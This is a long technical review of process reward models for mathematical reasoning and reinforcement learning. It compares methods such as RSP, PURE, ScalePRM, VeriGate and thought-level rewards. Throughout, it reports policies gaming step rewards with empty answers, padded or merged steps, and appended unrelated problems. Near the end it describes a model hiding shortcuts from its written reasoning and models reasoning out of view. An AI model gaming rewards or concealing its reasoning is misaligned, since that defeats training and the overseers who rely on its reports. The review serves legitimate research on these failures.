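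That test simulates right answers reached through bad reasoning, and this method treats a repaired trace the same way. Because the six-step trace ends in the right answer, training lowers the error estimate for every prefix, including those that end with the double count. The PRM may still learn to detect such mistakes from other traces, as the noise test suggests. But a prefix that contains an error is by definition still wrong after steps 5 and 6, so the method has no correct label for a repair.

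Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and outline a solution, which they did not test. Before scoring, some procedure would turn each prefix into a graph of the claims the policy has not retracted. After step 5, the graph would no longer include the claim that 2733 is the required total, and the error estimate could fall. However, the procedure would have to detect that step 5 retracts the claim, which is a large part of the verifier's job.

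### A state that can recover

Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, builds repair into the score. After each step, the trace is either in a good state, with no unresolved error, or in a bad one. For every step the PRM estimates a break probability $a_t$, the chance that the step turns a good state bad, and a repair probability $b_t$, the chance that it turns a bad state good. The probability of a good state is then

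$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - g_{t-1})\,b_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Setting every $b_t$ to zero gives the chain rule of conditional reward modelling. The table shows both versions applied to the six-step trace, with break and repair probabilities chosen for illustration.

| Step | Break | Repair | Score with repair | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Multiples of 5 sum to 1050 | – | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
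| 3. The total is 2733 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4. The answer looks like 2733 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 5. Multiples of 15 were counted twice | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 6. 2733 − 315 = 2418 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The loss compares $g_t$ with step labels where they exist, and the last value $g_T$ with the correctness of the final answer. A right answer can therefore mean that the trace was sound throughout or that it recovered from an error. The step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many solutions labelled only by their final answers. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error and so contain no repairs, which means the PRM has to learn to recognize repairs almost entirely from final answers.

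The PRM, built on Qwen3-4B, averaged 71.9% across six beam-search comparisons, 5.6 points more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A fairer baseline is a PRM with the same base model and training data but no link between states, which averaged 68.9%. In reinforcement learning, using the PRM as a reward only when all eight sampled answers to a problem were wrong gave an average accuracy of 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for answer rewards alone.

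Removing the repair probability lowered beam-search accuracy by 3.3 points, reinforcement-learning accuracy by 2.2, the ProcessBench score by 1.3 and best-of-N accuracy by 0.8. This is the most direct evidence that allowing for repair helps, but the effect is modest. The policies in the reinforcement-learning experiment were limited to 4,096 tokens, which leaves less room for repairs than a typical reasoning trace does.

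One of the best-of-N tests used answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model trained on R1's outputs. A single answer was right 51.6% of the time. RSP's choices were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary PRM trained only on the PRM800K labels. A simple verifier that gave every step the label of the final answer reached 62.4%, so most of RSP's gain comes from training on final answers, and modelling repair adds little.

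In the trained PRM, the previous score also affects the next one less than the example suggests. Raising the previous score from 0 to 1 raises the next by $1 - a_t - b_t$, which is 0.9 at step 4 of the example but had a median of only 0.09 in the trained PRM. The PRM therefore scores each prefix mostly from its text. The paper calls this selective propagation. Beam-search accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the final-answer loss could no longer influence earlier steps, so the link between scores still matters during training.

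### Training without an answer key

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without both step labels and final answers. A general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a batch of solutions in which each step up to a proposed first error carries a mark, "+" for right and "−" for wrong. If the proposed first error in solution $n$ is at step $j_n$, the joint score for $N$ solutions is

$$\mathcal{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log P(-\text{ at step } j_n) + \sum_{t<j_n} \log P(+\text{ at step } t)\Big],$$

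where the probabilities are those the language model gives to the marks. For a solution with no proposed error, every mark is "+" and the first term disappears. The PRM starts from the same language model and learns by reinforcement learning to propose positions with a high joint score.

Scoring solutions together lets the language model use earlier ones, with their proposed marks, as examples. But a batch in which every solution has the same pattern of marks can score highly regardless of what the solutions contain. Training therefore includes a penalty when too many of the proposed marks place the error at the first step or indicate no error.

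The resulting PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. When choosing among eight answers, it was right 60.1% of the time, about as often as a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels (60.0%).

The two PRMs differed more as rewards in reinforcement learning. With the human-labelled PRM, training collapsed within 50 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the unsupervised PRM, both models completed all 532 updates without signs of reward hacking. A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs, but later and less severely with the unsupervised one. It wrote empty or nonsensical answers after about 30 updates with the human-labelled PRM, while with the unsupervised PRM it wrote only a correct first step after about 100.

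To find the cause, the researchers trained another PRM by supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy no longer produced empty answers, but it still exploited the reward by putting its whole solution into a single step. The difference in behaviour therefore seems to come mainly from the labels, not the training method.

For the six-step trace, the best proposal is an error at step 3, and the joint score excludes the later steps. The language model is also instructed to mark every step after a mistake as wrong. The method therefore treats a mistake as permanent, even though it doesn't use human first-error labels.

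The researchers kept this PRM frozen during reinforcement learning, but they could in principle refit it on new traces, even for problems without known answers. However, the language model that judges the marks would still make the same kinds of mistakes, and no answer check would correct them if the policy learned to exploit them.

### Refitting under a rule that forbids repair

Fresh traces can correct a verifier's scores for prefixes that the old policy rarely wrote or usually failed to complete. Suppose a version of conditional reward modelling that learns only from final answers trains on 800 traces that begin with steps 1 to 4 of the example. The weak corrector repairs 100 of them and stops at 2733 in the other 700, so the best fit after step 4 is $S_4 = 0.125$. If the policy later becomes the strong corrector, it repairs 700 of 800, and refitting raises $S_4$ to 0.875, while a frozen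 verifier would still give 0.125.

But refitting can't raise a repaired trace's final score to 1. Under the chain rule $S_6$ can't exceed $S_4$, so a repaired trace ends with a score of 0.125 under the weak corrector and 0.875 under the strong one, although its answer is right in both cases. More traces would make these estimates more precise without bringing either closer to 1. RSP could score the weak corrector's repaired trace 0.125 after step 4 and 1 after step 5.

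Refitting RSP on final answers alone would make it worse in some ways. In the paper's tests, removing the step labels hardly affected best-of-N selection, but it lowered the ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2. It also lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning from 65.4% to 61.6%, below the 63.0% the policy reached without a PRM.

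## Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning

RSP's results without step labels suggest that training is a harder test for a verifier than best-of-N selection. A wrong score in selection affects one choice among existing answers, while every training update makes high-scoring text more likely, including text that scores highly by mistake.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Researchers accept this risk because a final-answer reward carries so little information. GRPO, the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, samples $G$ answers to a problem and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

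$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same $A_i$. Suppose two of eight answers to the problem about multiples of 3 and 5 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. In the repaired six-step trace, the double count in step 3 gets the same +1.73 as the correction in step 5. In a trace that stops at 2733, the two correct sums get the same −0.58 as the double count. These errors average out over many samples, because useful steps turn up more often in right answers. But R1's traces averaged almost 9,000 tokens on contest problems, and only a few of those tokens decide the result, so the averaging can take a great many samples.

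On hard problems there may be no signal, because every advantage is zero if every answer in the group is wrong. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$.

DeepSeek nevertheless gave up on PRMs early in R1's development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the three reasons given in the company's January 2025 report. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Third, a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model complicates the process.

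At least one frozen PRM stayed stable through training, as described in the previous section, so "inevitably" is too strong, but the general worry is sound. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

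### Filler and the sum of step scores

Part of the trouble may lie in how reinforcement learning adds up rewards. The usual credit for a step is its own reward plus all the later ones:

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i.$$

If the reward is the sum of the step scores and most scores are positive, a longer answer gets a higher reward. Four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 have a sum of 2.8. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum to 11.8, although the bad third step is still there. The minimum score is 0.2 in both cases.

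Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on this difference. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, the credit becomes

$$G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. To fit this into existing code, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight that grows as the reward falls, and then sums as usual:

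$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. Larger values of $T$ bring back some of the incentive to add filler. With $T = 1$, the first step's credit is 0.60 for the four scores above and rises to 0.80 when the ten filler steps are added. With $T = 0.1$, it rises only from 0.20 to 0.21.

A nine-step answer from a training run shows the effect of summing step rewards. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the PRM gave all of them positive scores. Four of the six steps that carry out the plan scored below zero. Under summed credit, the first step still got +2.54, while the first wrong step got −1.07. Such updates make planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to write plans without solving the problem. Under the softened minimum, every step got negative credit, with the largest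 penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen2.5 models. Training collapsed almost at once with summed credit, but with minimum credit the models did about as well as models trained on answer checks, in 30% as many training steps. The best model was also trained with a small amount of answer checking (10%) and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

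Using the minimum step score doesn't stop every exploit. Some policies cut their answers to one step or none, which leaves fewer chances for a low score. Cheng and colleagues changed the baseline they subtract from the rewards to counter this. Answer checks also had a weakness, because training could collapse within five updates when the checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive answers.

The bigger problem for long traces is that repairing a mistake cannot raise the minimum. If the six steps of the trace score 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95, steps 1 to 3 receive a credit of 0.1 and the rest receive zero, just as they would if the trace had stopped at 2733. The PRM gives the repair no credit, so only an answer check can reinforce it. Worse, a policy can keep its minimum high by never writing down a doubtful idea, and long reasoning depends on trying doubtful ideas.

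### Replacing the answer check with a verifier

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a policy without known answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. For each solution, they kept one written check that matched the majority on every step, and they trained a 14-billion-parameter generative PRM on these checks. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

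The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received a reward of 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "Yes" and the answer followed certain format rules. Its accuracy averaged 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 38% for the same training with true answers. Across six benchmarks, the averages were 47.4% and 43.9%. Some of these tests are small, and the lead on each AIME was a single problem. But the published averages over 16 answers per problem show a similar lead of 3.7 points, so the lead probably isn't due to luck in sampling the answers, though luck in the training runs is harder to rule out.

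Surprisingly, a fallible verifier gave a better reward than checking answers against the ground truth, perhaps because it can withhold reward from right answers with bad reasoning, which an answer check can't do. Writing out the reasons also seems to matter. Training with a version that gave step verdicts without explanations reached only 34.0% on the three-benchmark average, and training with one that judged only the answer reached 33.5%. On ProcessBench, however, the version without explanations scored higher than the one with them (67.5 against 65.7), so the ability to find first errors was a poor predictor of usefulness as a reward.

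The 41.1% result is weak evidence for step rewards as such, because the step verdicts affected the reward only through the final "Yes" or "No". Rahman and colleagues also tried using the verdicts directly. Their best method raised the average from 41.1% to 44.0% by keeping a token's advantage only where it agreed with the verdict on its step and setting it to zero elsewhere. If the PRM marks repairs as correct, a right answer to the example problem would then reinforce steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 but not the double count, and a wrong answer would discourage only the wrong steps.

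Other ways of using the step verdicts led the policy to exploit the reward. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial ones, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. When each step's reward was divided by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step. Without the format rules, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM judged that problem instead, and within 50 to 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to near zero.

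All of these policies produced at most 2,048 tokens per answer. The PRM also performed poorly on the lengthened solutions, marking few steps as wrong, so it would probably be easier to exploit with longer traces.

### Using a PRM only when every answer is wrong

A more cautious design relies mainly on the answer check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and a PRM only when all of them are wrong. RSP's reinforcement-learning experiment had the same restriction. Groups with no right answers are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced no right answer for 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and for 39.9% after one pass through the data.

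In those groups, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the result doesn't change if the PRM raises all of these sums for a problem by the same amount or rescales them by the same factor. This rules out one kind of reward hacking, but not padding a single answer with filler, which changes only that answer's sums. Suppose two wrong answers have steps that all score 0.5, but one has four steps and the other has eight. The first step of the longer answer gets an advantage of 1.90, and the first step of the shorter one gets 0.08. On average across each answer's steps, training encourages the longer answer and discourages the shorter one.

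The abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12% for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These figures average relative changes, so a small benchmark with low scores can dominate them. In percentage points, the average over the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one contest set, AMC. The ablations, averaged in the same way, are more informative.

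| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks, ordinary GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer checks, Dr. GRPO (a corrected variant) | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without the sum over later steps | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to hopeless groups matters far more than how the PRM distributes credit. The restriction alone raises the result with the crude product reward from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more elaborate step rewards add about one point. VeriGate beats the better answer-only method by only 1.2 points. These runs limited answers to 512 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long reasoning.

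### Rewarding thoughts in long traces

The thought-level rewards from He and colleagues (July 2025) are one of the few designs tested on reasoning models. The rewards go to thoughts, the merged runs of correct or incorrect steps described earlier. For traces with right answers, a judge model works backwards to get the step verdicts. It finds a step where the policy recognises a mistake, finds the earliest step that caused it, and judges the steps in between. In the six-step trace, it would start from step 5 and follow the mistake back to step 3.

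A correct thought earns $+r$ and a wrong one $-r$, while the last thought earns only the outcome advantage $A$ from GRPO. Each token's total is the sum of the rewards from its own thought onward. For the six-step trace, this gives

- $A$ for steps 5 and 6,
- $A - r$ for steps 3 and 4,
- $A - r + r = A$ for steps 1 and 2.

The rewards cancel, so correct thoughts get the same reward as they would from outcome rewards alone, and only the wrong thought gets less. Alternating between right and wrong thoughts can't raise the total reward. This method handles a repaired mistake much better than taking the minimum does.

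The penalty is $r = \alpha p$, where $p$ is the share of right answers in the group. With $\alpha = 1$ and two right answers in eight, steps 3 and 4 get 1.48 and the other steps get 1.73. When every answer is right, $A$ is zero and the penalty is largest, so the policy learns to avoid detours on problems it has mastered. When every answer is wrong, the method adds nothing. VeriGate's PRM works in the opposite cases, and nobody seems to have combined the two.

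When an answer is wrong, the penalty applies only to the thoughts behind the final response. A correct line of reasoning that the policy explored and then abandoned therefore gets an advantage of zero instead of a negative one. Correct steps that the response used, such as the two sums in a trace that ends at 2733, still get the full penalty.

He and colleagues trained two models that had learned from R1's outputs, and compared them with their own outcome-only runs on five mathematics benchmarks.

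| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Thought-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1 | 49.6 (850 steps) | 50.1 (140 steps) |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 65.3 (400 steps) | 67.2 (214 steps) |

The accuracy gains are small, especially for the smaller model, and the reduction in training steps overstates the saving in computation. The step counts leave out the judge's computation and the many solutions that the method sampled and judged but then discarded because they had received no thought-level reward. He and colleagues also picked the 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint after looking at its results on AIME, which is part of the test.

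The judge doesn't have to be strong. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the smaller model's average on four benchmarks only from 51.6% to 51.3%. This makes sense if the judge mostly has to find statements in the policy's output that an earlier step was wrong. But training with outcome rewards on a larger scale achieved much more. DeepScaleR, trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, reached 56.8% on the five benchmarks without step rewards.

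Zou and colleagues got larger gains from reinforcement learning with ReasonFlux-PRM, at 5.0 points for a reasoning model. The gains were smaller in an independent test that gave the PRM a smaller role.

### When the correct steps are known

Most of these comparisons don't separate whether step rewards help from whether the PRM is accurate. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided a learned PRM by comparing the policy's steps with reference solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched an expected intermediate calculation, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

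The policy solved 63.7% of test problems after training on the process reward alone, and 53.8% after training on the outcome reward alone. Mixtures with 90%, 50% and 10% process reward reached 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact order may not hold, but the ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is large and suggests that dense, accurate step rewards can help a small model a great deal. But the comparison isn't quite equal, since reference steps contain far more information than a final answer. Rewards based on reference steps also penalise valid solutions that use another method, which matters little in school arithmetic but much more in harder mathematics.

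Higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of traces were valid after process-only training, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with the 90% mixture. These results contradict the abstract's claim that process rewards produce more valid steps. The process-only traces were also furthest from the reference length, and often repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Evidently, a policy can earn rewards for matching calculations without connecting them into an argument, even when every reward is accurate.

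### Outcome training also produces judges

A separately trained PRM may be unnecessary if outcome training already teaches a model to judge steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompted reasoning models to find the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, while the best dedicated PRM in the comparison, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 78.3.

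R1 and QwQ differ from that PRM in many ways besides their training rewards, and R1's later training included curated examples. Better evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on final answers alone. The model got better at finding errors as it got better at solving problems. On GSM8K and MATH, its judging score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, before its accuracy had improved much. The TIPS control experiment showed no such benefit, but its model was already well trained, so the gain may come mainly early in training.

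R1 was also better at judging solutions to problems it could solve itself. It judged 82% of ProcessBench solutions correctly on those problems, and 69% on the ones it couldn't solve. Some of this gap must come from difficulty, since solutions to hard problems are also harder to check.

Feng and colleagues then used each reasoning model to choose among its own answers. With 32 answers per problem, QwQ-32B chose correctly on 90.0% of the 2024 AIME, one problem more than a majority vote or the Qwen PRM (both 86.7%). On the hardest problems, the models accepted many wrong answers. For one contest problem, QwQ marked 55 of its 64 answers as correct, but only two were. R1 accepted 39 of its own, of which 10 were right. Used as a reward, such a judge would mostly reinforce wrong answers on the problems where answer checks give the least signal.

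The study gives good reason to build verifiers from reasoning models. It doesn't show that step rewards are useless, because it never used them in training.

### Scoring written reasoning as a means of oversight

Step rewards might be worth using even if they didn't improve accuracy. Lightman and colleagues argued on safety grounds that they should produce reasoning people can follow, and the earlier DeepMind study had found that models trained with outcome rewards alone can make many wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

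A model trained only on valid reasoning can still reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every quantity and dependency. All the training traces were valid and needed at most 15 operations. On test problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. About half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and sound syntax, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity from the problem or a name that wasn't in it. Checking the arithmetic without comparing it to the problem would not have caught these errors.

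A few of these right answers were probably luck, because the arithmetic has only 23 possible results and always answering zero is right about 15% of the time. But a trace can also help a model without being a valid derivation. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on two versions of the traces with the opening sentences scrambled. The scrambled sentences made up 29% to 45% of the text, and none of the traces these models produced passed the checks. The model trained on the less scrambled version still solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a model trained to answer without any trace. These models had only 124 million parameters and learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so the percentages don't carry over to current reasoning models. The results do show that checking answers can't establish whether the reasoning is valid, and that the gap between correct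 answers and valid reasoning can widen on problems harder than the training set.

The argument against scoring the reasoning is that a policy may adapt its text to the scorer. In *VeriGate*, a policy trained on the product of Qwen's PRM scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM on hard problems, but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. A policy trained with the VeriGate method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved under 2% of the problems, so the first had mostly learned to get high scores from Qwen's PRM. Its highly rated wrong answers tended to be longer and have more steps.

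A more serious kind of adaptation is hiding information. Google described a case in its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall does not show that the model took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

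Scoring mathematical steps for correctness should create less pressure to conceal than penalising admissions of shortcuts does. A model can avoid the penalty by dropping the admission and keeping the shortcut. When a PRM gives a false equation a low score, it is scoring the mistake itself, so the most direct way for the model to avoid that score is to write a true equation.

Some PRMs blur this distinction. Under the first-error rule, step 5 of the six-step trace gets a low score even though the model correctly admits its mistake there. Training on that score gives the policy an incentive not to admit mistakes. Thought-level rewards avoid penalising the admission itself, but the judge finds the mistake by looking for the admission. If the policy switched from 2733 to 2418 without admitting the mistake, the judge might find nothing to penalise, and the wrong thought would keep its full credit.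 Neither study of these rewards measured whether admissions became rarer, although they would be easy to count.

The policy can also avoid a low step score by leaving the step out and doing the work internally. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so this is becoming more feasible. A PRM can then give high scores to a derivation that had little to do with how the model found the answer.

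One compromise is to score only the final response, as Shao and colleagues did with finished proofs, and give no step rewards for the thinking trajectory. A verifier would then check the solution, while training would put less pressure on the reasoning to look good. But the same network writes both parts, so habits it learns in one could spread to the other. The compromise also gives up the finer credit assignment within long traces that made step rewards attractive for reinforcement learning.
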